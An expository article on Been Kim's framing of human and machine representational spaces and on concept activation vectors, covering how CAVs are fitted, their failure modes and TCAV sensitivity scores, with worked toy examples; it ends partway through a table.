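# Explaining Deep Networks Through Human Concepts: Been Kim's Representational Spaces and the Methods Built on Them

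## Kim's framing of human and machine representational spaces

Concept-based explanation is an approach to interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how trained models arrive at their outputs. It describes what happens inside a model in everyday or professional terms, such as "striped" for a photograph or "fused glands" for a tissue sample, instead of listing the pixels and internal numbers behind a decision. Been Kim, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and previously at Google Brain, led the work on one of its best-known methods, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). In her view, people and machines each have a representational space, roughly the set of things they can represent, and interpretability is the work of communicating between the two.

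Kim has put this idea in two forms, which differ more than they first seem to. The first, from 2017, is a short piece of mathematics about translation. The second is a drawing of two overlapping circles, which she has used in talks since 2022. Both assume familiarity with some vocabulary about neural networks.

### Inside an image classifier

A network that sorts photographs into classes such as "zebra", "fire engine" and "dogsled" receives each photograph as a list of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has three brightness values per pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. The network runs this list through a series of layers, each made of many small units. A unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it, adjusts the result in a simple way, often by turning negative results into zero, and passes it on. The number a unit produces for a given photograph is its activation.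 During training, an automatic procedure changes the weights little by little until the network gives the right class for most of the training photographs, without anyone specifying what each unit should represent.

The activations of one layer, listed in order, form a vector, usually written f_l(x) for layer l and input x. If a layer had only two units, one could plot each photograph as a point on a graph, with the first activation on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, so each photograph is a point in a space with one dimension per unit, where distances and directions are still defined.

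The network outputs one number per class, called the class score or logit. Its answer is the class with the highest logit.

Suppose a toy layer has two units, a photograph gives them activations of 3 and 1, and the rest of the network computes the zebra logit as twice the first activation minus the second. The logit is 5. Raising the first activation by 0.1 raises the logit by 0.2, and raising the second by 0.1 lowers it by 0.1. The list of these rates, (2, −1), is the gradient of the zebra logit. In a real network, the later layers compute something more complicated than a fixed weighted sum, so the gradient varies between photographs and predicts the effect of small changes only. The gradient can also be taken with respect to the pixels, and this is the starting point for many saliency maps, which shade an image according to how much each pixel supposedly counted.

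A linear classifier sorts points by drawing a straight boundary between them. For the toy layer, one might call a photograph "striped" whenever its two activations add up to more than 3. That boundary is a straight line, and the arrow (1, 1) crosses it at a right angle, pointing to the striped side. The photograph at (3, 1) falls on that side because its activations add up to 4. With a thousand units, the boundary is a flat surface called a hyperplane, and the arrow has a thousand entries. A researcher can fit such a classifier to a trained network's activations without changing the network, and "striped" need not be one of the network's output classes.

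David Bau, who studies the internals of networks at Northeastern University, told Yascha Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that most questions about a network come down to what it knows and what it uses. A clean boundary between striped and plain photographs shows that the activations carry information about stripes, but it doesn't show whether the zebra score depends on that information.

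### Interpretation as a function from E_m to E_h

The paper that introduced TCAV, by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, starts from a mismatch: models operate on pixel values and activations, while people think in concepts. It treats the state of a model as a point in a vector space E_m. The basis vectors of this space, the directions from which one can build every other point in it, correspond to data such as input features and activations. People work in a different space, E_h, whose basis vectors correspond to human concepts. An interpretation of the model is then a function

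g : E_m → E_h

that takes a machine state and returns a description in human concepts. When g is linear, Kim and colleagues call it a linear interpretability. Linearity means that g reads each concept off as a weighted sum of the machine's numbers. In the toy layer, "add the two activations" would be the linear reading for "striped", and doubling both activations would double it. A linear g has no way to express a concept that is present when either of two units is active but absent when both are.

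The paper describes the basis vectors of E_h as implicit and the set of concepts behind them as unknown. This is understandable, since nobody can write down a complete set of basis concepts for human thought, and it means that nobody computes g as a whole. The user defines one concept at a time by collecting examples of it, and the method looks for a direction in activation space that corresponds to those examples. Although g formally maps from machine to human, in practice the user starts with a human concept, such as "striped", and asks whether the network has a counterpart and whether the zebra score is sensitive to it.

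In Quanta Magazine's 2019 interview *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*, Kim described her method as a "translator for humans". She pointed out that people talk to each other about a dog's really puffy hair, not the colour values of pixels 100 to 200. Her aim then was modest. She compared it to a chainsaw manual, which lets someone use the saw safely without knowing how the motor works. A doctor can get similar assurance from a diagnostic model by confirming that it relies on the signs the doctor would use. On this view, people understand a machine by finding useful human knowledge reflected in it. Kim also noted that the method cannot test for a concept that users cannot express in the model's medium; "love", for example, is hard to show in pictures.

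The 2017 paper also says that g need not be perfect. It may fail to explain some of E_m, and it will unavoidably miss some human concepts in E_h. These gaps seem like a practical caveat in that paper, but five years later they had become Kim's main subject.

### Two circles and move 37

In her 2022 keynote at the International Conference on Learning Representations, Kim described the representational spaces of humans and machines as only partly overlapping (AIhub, *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2*, 2022). Later work labels the machine's space M and the human space H, so M∩H is the overlap, H−M is what only humans represent, and M−H is what only machines represent. In a Stanford lecture the next year, *Model Interpretability & Editing*, Kim (2023) gave "this dog is fluffy" as an example from the human space, which her listeners understood at once because they share much the same vocabulary.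 An image classifier plausibly also represents fluffiness in some form, which would put the sentence in the overlap.

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, then one of the strongest players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game surprised the commentators, who said almost unanimously that no human would play it. Dean (2026) reports in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the engineers put the chance of a human choosing the move at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to respond. He lost that game and the match, four games to one. Kim, who is from South Korea, remembers a talkative commentator of the highest professional rank going quiet and then calling it a very strange move. She would like to ask the program how it knew, but she warned her Stanford audience that her lecture would not answer that question.

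The two versions differ in what makes translation difficult. In the E_m and E_h version, the user already has the concept, and the question is whether the network has a counterpart. If the search fails, either the method was too crude or the network has no such concept. In the version with circles, part of what the network represents has no human counterpart. No function g, however good, could translate it, because E_h has nothing to map it to. Translation becomes possible only after people learn something new, which amounts to adding a dimension to E_h. In the abstract for the ICLR keynote *Beyond interpretability*, Kim accordingly sets a different goal from the chainsaw manual, which is to develop a language that lets people learn from AI. Like all languages, it would be imperfect, and it would shape both the people and future AI.

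The later version, M, is less exact than E_m, which one can compute with. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a paper Kim co-wrote on the chess program AlphaZero, explains that a representational space gives rise to knowledge and abilities. It then uses "representational space" and "knowledge" interchangeably, so M means roughly what a machine knows. This is a large step, because a layer's activation space contains every possible direction, including many that correspond to nothing useful, and nobody would say the machine knows all of them. The circles are sets of concepts, and the vector space is at most where one looks for them.

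In the slides for her Stanford lecture, *Chasing my dreams to communicate with machines* (2023), Kim also distinguishes both circles from what people *think* machines know. She lists three possible reasons why this differs from what machines do know. Researchers may have built their tools on wrong assumptions, the tools may not do what their users expect, or the content may be beyond human understanding. Only the last reason concerns M−H. A puzzling explanation is therefore weak evidence of an alien concept, since faulty tools produce puzzling explanations too.

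### Jeong and the alignment problem

In a December 2023 talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) ties the diagram to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act reliably in accordance with human values. She makes the usual split between the normative question of which values to encode and the technical question of how to encode them. She then asks the audience to imagine aligning two people from different cultures, each with a circle of concepts that their vocabulary can describe. One of them is Korean and wants to convey *jeong*, which Kim describes as a feeling somewhere between liking and loving that is never romantic and grows slowly. An English speaker can understand that description and still not have the concept. To acquire it, they would need to learn a good deal about Korean culture, which Kim describes as expanding what they know.

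When Kim says that a concept has no translation, she means that a listener can understand a description of it only after taking in a lot of surrounding context. She expects machine concepts to require even more context, because people from distant cultures still have families and want to survive, whereas people and machines do not have these things in common.

Kim argues that if M equalled H, alignment would be easier, though not easy. People would agree on a value, perhaps with the help of a device like the veil of ignorance (choosing principles without knowing one's own place in society), write it down in shared terms and begin the engineering. Because M is not H, problems can arise before that stage. Some values that people care about cannot be expressed in the machine's vocabulary. The machine may represent others in a form that people cannot recognise, so they cannot check or refer to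 them. Kim adds that behaviour nobody prepared for is also likely to come from M−H. She proposes that people learn some of what lies in M−H, which would help them build machines that can communicate with humans.

By July 2025, Kim had named the two directions between the spaces. According to the post *is interpretability for control or for science* (2025), an attendee's account of her workshop talk *Agentic Interpretability and Neologism* (2025), she called the movement from M to H "interpretability" and bringing the machine's representation closer to human understanding "controllability."

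The step from "M is not H" to "people must expand H" is the one most open to dispute. In 2023 an audience member asked why one should not instead restrict M by building machines that use only concepts people already have. Kim explained why people should not try to learn all of M, since it is too big, there is little time, and parts of it may be impossible for human intelligence to grasp. Those reasons are sensible, but they don't address whether to restrict M. Restriction remains a serious option, and the best argument against it comes from elsewhere in her talk, where she hopes that whatever lies behind moves like the 37th will benefit medicine and science. A machine confined to M∩H could not provide those benefits. How much that matters depends on whether one wants the machine as a teacher or as a tool that is safe to use.

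### Proceeding as if M were H

Kim thinks her own field went wrong by ignoring the difference between the human and machine spaces. Researchers wanted to know the machine's reasons but had no idea what its space, M, looked like, so they "shoehorned" everything into the overlap. In the 2023 talk she names feature attribution, which includes saliency maps, and feature visualisation, and says that her own work falls into many of these categories. She reports that this work "didn't go very well", as experiments and later a mathematical proof showed for popular attribution methods. She thinks researchers assumed they would understand an explanation made of pixels because people can look at pixels, and that without a measurable goal they couldn't tell, over years of work, that they were getting no closer.

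*Been Kim*, an essay she wrote looking ahead to 2023, gives an example. A team at the University of Tübingen found that image networks respond more to texture, such as an elephant's skin, than to shape. A viewer who sees a saliency map highlight the elephant's contour may conclude that the network recognised the outline, as a person would. But the network may have been responding to the skin just inside the outline. The highlighted pixels are the same either way, so the viewer is using a human concept to interpret them.

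TCAV, Kim's best-known method, also looks only for concepts that a person supplies, so it is confined by design to the overlap between the human and machine spaces. This limit is a problem only if one treats the results as an account of everything the network represents. A doctor who suspects that a cancer model relies on a bluish colour artefact in the slides can test for "blue", and the test addresses that suspicion whatever else the network represents. Kim still considers even saliency maps useful where they happen to match the user's goal, for instance in generating hypotheses when little is at stake.

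### Whose H, how much, and of what

The diagram shows a single human circle, H, but humans don't share a single representational space. The Korean concept of jeong, for example, lies inside H for Koreans and outside it for most of Kim's audience. When asked whether M and H could ever coincide, Kim said no, because this doesn't happen even between two people, and two Koreans in a room disagree. She also asks who would count as the frontier of human knowledge in medicine, given that good doctors disagree. If H means everything that any human represents, M−H is small and interesting, but if H means what a particular user represents, M−H contains a great deal that another person could simply explain. M isn't a single space either, since a Go program and a zebra classifier have little in common, and Kim expects that people would need different languages for different tasks.

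A person can grasp a concept to a greater or lesser degree, so the boundary of H is not sharp. Kim concedes that people can perhaps explain move 37 in retrospect, in pages of detail, but says they cannot generalise it. This suggests that having a concept means being able to apply it to new cases, which people can do well or badly. As one of her questioners observed, plenty of trained researchers know the term "p-value" and misuse it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), another paper Kim co-wrote, proposes a way to measure this ability: show a person new inputs, ask whether the machine's concept applies to each, and score the answers against the machine's own. Membership in H then becomes a number for a given person and set of inputs, which is more useful than sorting concepts into those inside the circle and those outside it.

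Using new vocabulary also does not show that a person has understood a machine's ideas. *When AI Becomes Routine* (2026), a study of Korean Go commentary, found that after AlphaGo, commentators began using win rates, point gaps and phrases of the form "it says". These expressions report a program's evaluation, and a commentator can use them fluently without understanding the idea behind the move.

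A claim that M−H is large also means little without a definition of "concept", and the papers define it differently. The TCAV paper defines a concept by a set of example inputs. Schut and colleagues note that several definitions are possible and choose "a unit of knowledge" that is useful for a task, stripped of irrelevant information, and teachable to another agent. The 2025 paper on agentic interpretability counts any property whose value is determined by some function of the machine, from "the machine refuses to answer" to "neuron 1383 fires". Under this last definition, M is enormous and M−H is trivially large, but under Schut and colleagues' definition they could both be quite small.

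Some of what looks like M−H is probably M∩H that nobody has labelled yet. Researchers had long cited a unit in an image model that responds to both fox faces and the fronts of cars, apparently an arbitrary combination with no human equivalent. In October 2026, as Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire proposed that the unit detects pointy objects. It also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. If he is right, the unit represents a concept people could already understand. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such interpretations can guarantee a complete picture, since a unit may play a different role in combination with other units.

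Placing Move 37 in M−H is a reasonable conjecture, but it is still a conjecture. Schut and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge people lack. They are interested only in the last two. AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible continuations, and if it chose the move mainly because it had looked further ahead than a person can, there may be no new concept for people to learn. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) write only that AlphaGo "may have had" a general concept that motivated the move.

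In the same paper, Hewitt and colleagues respond to the objection that the overlap is too blurry to be useful by blurring it further. They expect that even where a concept seems to lie in both circles, careful inspection would show that the machine's version differs from the human one. They cite the "sentiment neuron", a single unit that OpenAI researchers found in 2017 to correlate reasonably well with whether a text's tone is positive or negative. Because people are inclined to find human-like things in networks, the label "sentiment" encourages them to stop looking. Hewitt and colleagues would instead mark it as the machine's own concept, which overlaps with the human one but probably differs from it in systematic ways. They also propose new words for such concepts.

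They present this difference as a premise. The sentiment neuron illustrates it more than proves it, since an imperfect correlation does not show where the two concepts differ or whether the gap is wider than between two human readers. Taken literally, the premise would also leave nothing in the overlap between the two spaces. It is better read as a warning that how closely the concepts must match depends on the purpose. The doctor using the cancer model only needs the network's "fused glands" to match hers on the specimens she is likely to see. Someone who relies on a network's concept of harm to keep it safe also needs a match on unusual inputs, where nobody has compared the two.

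Some researchers accept this but expect the gap to close by itself as models grow, because the shared region has already expanded quickly. Hewitt and colleagues give two reasons for doubt. First, models still change their answers drastically when one meaningless word in a prompt changes, which people cannot reason about. Second, systems that surpass human performance should widen the gap, because people by definition do not yet know how to do what those systems can. The second reason holds only if a machine that outperforms people does so with different concepts. As with move 37, it could instead be calculating further with familiar ones.

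## Defining a concept by examples and finding its direction in the network

Kim and colleagues use a linear classifier to turn a user's examples of a concept into a direction in one layer's activation space. They call this direction a concept activation vector (CAV).

### Fitting a CAV

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Collect inputs that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects.
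2. Collect negatives to contrast them with, such as random photographs.
3. Choose a layer l of the trained network.
4. Run all the inputs through the network and record their activations f_l(x).
5. Set some inputs aside and fit a linear classifier to the rest. It has a weight vector w and an offset b, chosen so that w · f_l(x) + b is positive for the concept examples and negative for the others, as far as possible.
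6. Divide w by its length. The result is the CAV, an arrow of length 1 at a right angle to the boundary, pointing to the concept side.
7. Check the classifier on the inputs set aside.

Suppose the layer has two units. Three striped photographs have activations (3,1), (4,2) and (3,3), and three random ones have (1,1), (0,2) and (1,3). The first activation is at least 3 for the striped photographs and at most 1 for the random ones. The second takes the values 1, 2 and 3 in both groups, so it doesn't help separate them. The boundary with the widest gap on both sides is the vertical line where the first activation equals 2, and the CAV is (1,0). This boundary would classify a striped test photograph at (2.5,4) correctly and misclassify one at (1.8,0).

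### Choosing the examples, the negatives and the layer

For the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. These were enough to identify "arms" as more important than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with an earlier finding that computer-generated pictures of a dumbbell included an arm. Other researchers use more examples, often between 50 and 200.

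In a layer with a thousand units, some hyperplane will separate almost any 30 images from any other 30, because there are so few images compared with units. Kim and colleagues warn that even a randomly chosen set of images produces a CAV. A perfect score on the images used for fitting is therefore no evidence that the CAV represents the concept. The main reason to collect more images is that they constrain the direction and leave enough to hold out for a meaningful test.

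Someone also has to decide what counts as an example of a concept. In *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval*, Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024) propose using knowledge graphs, databases such as WordNet and Wikidata that link each concept to broader and narrower ones. A user who enters "house" first picks the building over the television drama, the music genre and the US House of Representatives. After looking at some examples, the user can switch to a broader concept such as "building" or a narrower one such as "cottage" or "tree house", and the software then fetches pictures from Wikimedia Commons. Tětková and colleagues report that CAVs from such collections are robust and accurate. The user also has to decide whether a tree house counts as a house, which a quick image search leaves to chance.

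Random negative examples are easy to collect, and they let a CAV represent "striped" in contrast to whatever else appears in photographs. But the two groups may differ in more than the concept. If the striped examples are close-ups of fabric and the random ones are ordinary scenes, a classifier can do well by separating close-ups from scenes.

A relative CAV avoids this by using related concepts as the negatives. For stripes, Kim and colleagues trained the classifier to separate striped textures from dotted and meshed ones. Since all of them are textures, the classifier has to rely on what distinguishes stripes from dots and mesh. Many of their experiments, including the one on zebras, use relative CAVs. However, a relative CAV has a narrower meaning. One fitted to brown hair against black hair orders pictures from one to the other, and its value for a picture without hair means very little.

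The best layer depends on the concept. Kim and colleagues found that classifiers for colours were accurate throughout the network, while those for objects and people became more accurate towards the output. Late layers also affect the prediction more directly, so they are a good choice for objects, but they lose some information. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found in *Explaining Explainability* that classifiers for "dark corners" and "dark borders" became less accurate in the later layers of a network that detects skin cancer, probably because these concepts depend on position in the image. They recommend fitting CAVs in several layers.

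### Checking a fitted CAV

The basic check is the classifier's accuracy on the inputs set aside for testing. Kim and colleagues used a test set one third the size of the training set. With 30 concept images and 30 random ones, that leaves 15 test images, so one mistake changes the accuracy by almost seven percentage points. According to Nicolson and colleagues, CAV classifiers typically reach 80 to 95 percent.

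A second check is to sort images not used in the fitting by their cosine similarity to the CAV. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes with a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the CEOs in the example photographs wore suits and ties. Sorting neckties with a CAV for "model women" put pictures of women wearing neckties first. The CEO vector evidently contained something about clothing that a user might not have intended and could not have detected from accuracy alone.

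One can also generate an image from a CAV. An automatic procedure starts with random noise and gradually changes the pixels so that the activations move further along the CAV. Kim and colleagues produced recognisable pictures this way for "knitted texture", "corgi" and "Siberian husky". Both visual checks are good at exposing a badly wrong CAV. They are weaker as confirmation, because a viewer who expects to see a corgi will do so fairly easily, and neither check measures how far the direction is from the right one.

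### Why an accurate classifier can give a poor direction

Suppose stripes raise the first activation by s and do not change the second, while an unrelated property such as brightness raises both by d. Each photograph then has activations (s + d, d). Let s be 1 for striped photographs and 0 for plain ones, and let d be 0, 2 or 4. The striped photographs lie at (1,0), (3,2) and (5,4), and the plain ones at (0,0), (2,2) and (4,4).

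The first activation alone doesn't separate striped photographs from plain ones, because it is 1 for a dark striped photograph and 4 for a bright plain one. Subtracting the second activation from the first cancels the brightness and leaves 1 for striped photographs and 0 for plain ones, so the best classifier points along (1,−1). But adding stripes to a photograph moves its activations along (1,0), which is 45 degrees from the classifier's direction.

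This error matters when someone uses the CAV to measure influence. If the later layers compute the zebra logit as the first activation plus twice the second, adding stripes raises the logit at a rate of 1. Moving along the classifier's direction, scaled to length 1, changes the logit at a rate of (1 − 2)/√2, or about −0.7. The user would conclude that stripes lower the zebra logit, even though the classifier made no mistakes.

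Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call such unrelated variation a distractor. Their remedy is to reverse the regression. A classifier predicts the concept label from the activations, whereas their pattern-CAV predicts each activation from the label. If a is the activation vector and t the label, the pattern-CAV is

cov(a, t) / var(t),

which for a label with two values points from the average activation without the concept to the average with it. In the example these averages are (2,2) and (3,2), so their difference is (1,0), the right answer. The pattern-CAV also does not turn away from the concept when one activation happens to run on a much larger scale than the others. A classifier gives a large-scale activation a small weight, and its direction then tilts towards the rest unless the user rescales the activations first.

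To test this, Pahde and colleagues needed concepts they could add and remove at will. They put timestamps on some skin-lesion images, brightened some hand X-rays and used synthetic birds with exchangeable parts. The change in activations between the two versions of an image gave them a true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, a standard image network, pattern-CAVs lay closer to the true direction, while ordinary CAVs separated the images better. The closer match is not very surprising, since an average difference between groups should resemble the average of individual differences, but it is the right comparison for anyone who wants to know what adding the concept does.

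Their practical results were more mixed. They retrained networks to make the output stop depending on the direction of an unwanted artefact, such as a timestamp. In VGG16, an attribution method assigned 0.62 of the image's relevance to the timestamp before retraining, 0.26 after retraining with a pattern-CAV, and 0.55 after retraining with a CAV from the usual linear classifier. In ResNet-18, that share hardly changed with either CAV. With the pattern-CAV, ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.73 on images that all carried the timestamp, but fell from 0.84 to 0.76 on clean images.

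A difference of averages removes a distractor only if the distractor is equally common in both groups. If the striped examples in the toy layer were also brighter, with an average d of 3 instead of 2, the difference would be (2,1), which mixes stripes with brightness. Choosing the examples carefully therefore matters even more for pattern-CAVs. Pahde and colleagues concede that an ordinary classifier may be better for detecting whether a concept is present, because the boundary then matters more than the direction.

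### Concepts that no single direction captures

Both kinds of CAV assume that the concept has a direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that nothing in training guarantees this, because the network is trained to separate classes, without concept labels. In their example, a network distinguishes zebras, tigers, lions and cows. Suppose zebras lie around (3,3) in some layer, tigers around (0,0), lions around (3,0) and cows around (0,3). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, so the network can classify all four. But no straight line has both striped animals on one side and both plain ones on the other. The difference of averages gives no direction either, because both groups average to (1.5,1.5).

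The network in this example still distinguishes striped animals from plain ones, because each group forms its own clusters. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept by a region that may have several separate parts. They use a kernel, a function that returns a high value for two nearby points and a low value for distant ones. Roughly, a new point belongs to the concept if it is closer by this measure to the positive examples than to the negative ones. They draw the boundary with a support vector classifier, which needs to keep only some of the examples.

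The regions classified unseen examples substantially better than CAVs did on handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird photographs, especially in the last layers. These layers have fewer units, so a flat boundary is harder to find. The comparison used 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept.

A region has no single arrow to step along, so Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the usual measure of influence with the share of a class's inputs that fall inside the region. They then check how well each measure tracks the share of inputs in the class that show the concept according to human labels:

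| Dataset | Correlation for regions | Correlation for CAVs |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that their region-based scores reflect the association between classes and concepts more faithfully than CAV-based scores do. That is true of association, but the comparison favours regions, because the share of a class's examples inside a concept's region estimates how often the concept is present, which is exactly what the human labels record. The CAV-based score measures whether the prediction would change with the concept, and a network may well represent a bird's wing colour without using it. Crabbé and van der Schaar chose concepts with a clear link to the classes, which makes it plausible that the networks use them but doesn't prove it.

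Their medical example has a similar weakness. They trained a network to predict deaths among 171,942 men with prostate cancer and found that one of its layers separated the five grades doctors use with 90 to 100 percent accuracy. They took this to mean that the network had rediscovered the grading system, but doctors compute the grade from two scores that were already among the network's five or so inputs, so the layer may only have preserved them. A linear classifier was also sufficient, so the example is not evidence that regions are necessary. The stronger argument for regions is the case where a linear classifier does poorly on held-out examples and a kernel classifier does well. In that case, a failed CAV search does not show that the network lacks the concept.

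### Layers, related concepts and positions

Nicolson and colleagues studied three ways a CAV can mean something other than its label. Some of their experiments use Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes that lets them control which properties occur together.

The first problem is that CAVs for the same concept in two layers are usually not equivalent. They are equivalent only if adding the first CAV in the earlier layer has the same effect, for every input, as adding the second in the later layer. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this requires the computation between the layers to be linear, apart from a component that repeats exactly with each step along the CAV, which is unlikely. Ordinary layers don't meet this condition. For example, if a unit replaces negative values with zero, raising its input from −3 to −2 doesn't change its output, but raising it from 2 to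 3 adds 1. No single step in the next layer matches both effects.

The choice of layer can change the conclusion an analyst reaches. Nicolson and colleagues tested ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into everyday classes, and found that the classifier for "striped" was more than 96 percent accurate in every layer they tested. They then used the TCAV score, which is the share of a class's images for which a small step along the CAV raises the class score. By this measure, "striped" had a positive effect on "tiger" and "leopard" in one late layer but no clear effect in earlier ones. They also computed a consistency score, which is 1 if the results from all layers fall on the same side of a random baseline and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.868 for ResNet-50 and 0.841 for Elements, so most results agreed. But the score was 0.5 or lower in 14 percent of cases for ResNet-50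 and 23 percent for Elements, which means that the results from at least a quarter of the layers fell on the opposite side of the baseline from the rest.

The second problem is entanglement, where a CAV for one concept also responds to another. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements. When colours and shapes occurred independently, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, a small similarity appeared. When red and triangle always occurred together, the two CAVs were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. The "red" CAV also pointed away from the CAVs for "blue" and "green" because a shape has only one colour. It therefore represented "red and not blue or green".

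In the second version, "red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangle", although colour is irrelevant to that class. The network correctly recognised all 2,374 striped triangles among 5,000 test images, and Nicolson and colleagues infer that it probably did not use red and that the score was misleading. The result does show that red was unnecessary for correct answers, but every red shape in that dataset was a triangle, so red could still have added to the class score without changing any answer. Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the CAVs of related concepts before interpreting any scores.

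The third problem is that a CAV can depend on where the concept appears in the example images. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors all over the image, so a layer's activations form a grid, with one number per detector at each position. Fitting a CAV flattens this grid into one long vector in which each position has its own weights. If most of the examples have stripes on the left, the CAV will mean "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues rearrange the CAV into a grid again and compute the length of the piece at each position, which shows the positions that contribute most. They also use CAVs for specific positions to test whether a network's response to a concept depends on where it appears. For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", a CAV for stripes on the left had a high score, whereas one for stripes on the right often did no better than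 random.

### Dependence on the example images

Even with the same network, layer and label, the choice of image collection can change a CAV almost completely. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) fitted CAVs for 32 concepts in a scene-recognition network, first with examples from ADE20k and then with examples from Pascal. The classifiers performed well with both collections, averaging 92 for ADE20k and 88 for Pascal on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 means that every image with the concept ranks above every image without it. Yet the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. For "ceiling" it was 0.27, and for "rock" it was slightly negative. Two random directions in a space of 500 dimensions typically have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so the average pair was close to unrelated.

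Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the collections differ too much in content. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 percent of Pascal images and 0.5 percent of ADE20k images. Distractors are a plausible mechanism. Each classifier would tilt its direction to cancel whatever else varies in its own collection, so the two directions would differ even though both classifiers stayed accurate. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend taking examples from a collection that resembles the network's training data. They also recommend using only concepts that a classifier can learn easily, because it is doubtful that a concept can explain a class that is easier to learn than the concept itself. In one case, "toilet", "shower" and "bathtub" were all harder to learn than "bathroom".

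The negatives matter as much as the positives, as Nicolson and colleagues found with a skin-cancer network. They used expert labels for medical concepts such as "irregular streaks", with 70 images per concept. With random negatives, the classifiers reached only 50 to 65 percent accuracy, hardly better than guessing. With images that experts had marked as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 percent, but concepts with opposite meanings often had the most similar CAVs. The CAV for "regular vascular structures", for instance, had a positive similarity only with the one for "irregular vascular structures". Nicolson and colleagues think this happened because the two concepts shared negatives, so both CAVs mainly represented a difference from that set.

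They concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could produce meaningful results. This is worrying because the results looked fine. With both kinds of negatives, many scores were consistent across layers, and the irregular features counted towards cancer, as a doctor would expect. A user who checked only whether the explanation agreed with medical knowledge would have accepted it.

### Random variation and computing cost

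The CAV also changes slightly with each new sample of random negatives. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) keep the concept examples fixed and increase the number N of random ones. They prove that, under mild conditions, the sum of the variances of the CAV's entries shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Experiments with images, tables, text and combined image-text models, using between 10 and 300 random examples per CAV, showed roughly the same decline.

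The variance of TCAV scores, by contrast, often falls at first and then levels off. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this mainly to images whose sensitivity to the concept is close to zero, so that a tiny change in the CAV flips its sign. For a stable score, they therefore recommend fitting several CAVs with modest samples and averaging the scores. If the goal is instead a stable direction, for instance to remove a bias from a network, they recommend using the same computing budget to put as many random examples as possible into one CAV.

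To get stable directions, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of averages, which for two groups is the same as the pattern-CAV. Schmalwasser and colleagues, whom they cite, found it about 46 times faster on average than fitting a classifier. In Wenkmann and Garreau's test on tabular data, it was the most stable method for a given computing time. The computation needed for a CAV grows in proportion to N with all the methods they tested, while for a concept activation region it grows with the square of N.

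Wenkmann and Garreau also report that the different methods produce very similar CAVs, which is hard to reconcile with the gap that Pahde and colleagues measured. Different regularisation settings may explain the discrepancy. Strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, pulls a classifier's direction towards the difference of averages, so the methods can agree in one implementation and diverge in another. A larger N only brings the CAV closer to the limit set by the concept examples and the collection from which the negatives are drawn. If the striped examples are all close-ups of fabric, adding more random photographs will make the CAV more stable, but it will still represent close-ups of fabric.

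## Measuring how much a prediction depends on a concept

A CAV can be accurate even if the network doesn't use the concept. Kim and colleagues measure how much a class score depends on the concept by combining the CAV with the gradient of that score at the same layer.

### Conceptual sensitivity

Let h_k be the function that the layers after layer l compute for class k, so that h_k(f_l(x)) is the logit of class k for input x. Let v be the CAV, an arrow of length 1. The conceptual sensitivity of class k to the concept, for this input, is

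S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [h_k(f_l(x) + εv) − h_k(f_l(x))] / ε = ∇h_k(f_l(x)) · v

In the middle expression, we move the photograph's activations a tiny distance ε along the CAV and divide the resulting change in the logit by ε. The expression on the right gives the same number by multiplying each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the CAV and adding up the products. Conceptual sensitivity is a single number for the whole photograph, whereas a saliency map has a value for every pixel.

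If a layer has two units, the CAV for "striped" is (1, 0), and the gradient of the zebra logit for a zebra photograph is (0.6, −0.2), then the sensitivity is 0.6 × 1 + (−0.2) × 0 = 0.6. A step of 0.1 along the CAV therefore raises the zebra logit by about 0.06.

A tilted CAV can reverse the sign of the sensitivity, as in the earlier brightness example. For a photograph with gradient (0.2, 0.5), the CAV (1, 0) gives a sensitivity of 0.20. The tilted CAV (1, −1), scaled to length 1, gives (0.2 − 0.5)/√2, or about −0.21.

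### The TCAV score

The TCAV score for a class is the share of its inputs with a positive sensitivity. The table shows five zebra photographs and their sensitivities for both directions.

| Gradient | Sensitivity along (1,0) | Sensitivity along (1,−1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6,−0.2) | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| (0.1,0.5) | 0.1 | −0.28 |
| (−0.3,0.4) | −0.3 | −0.49 |
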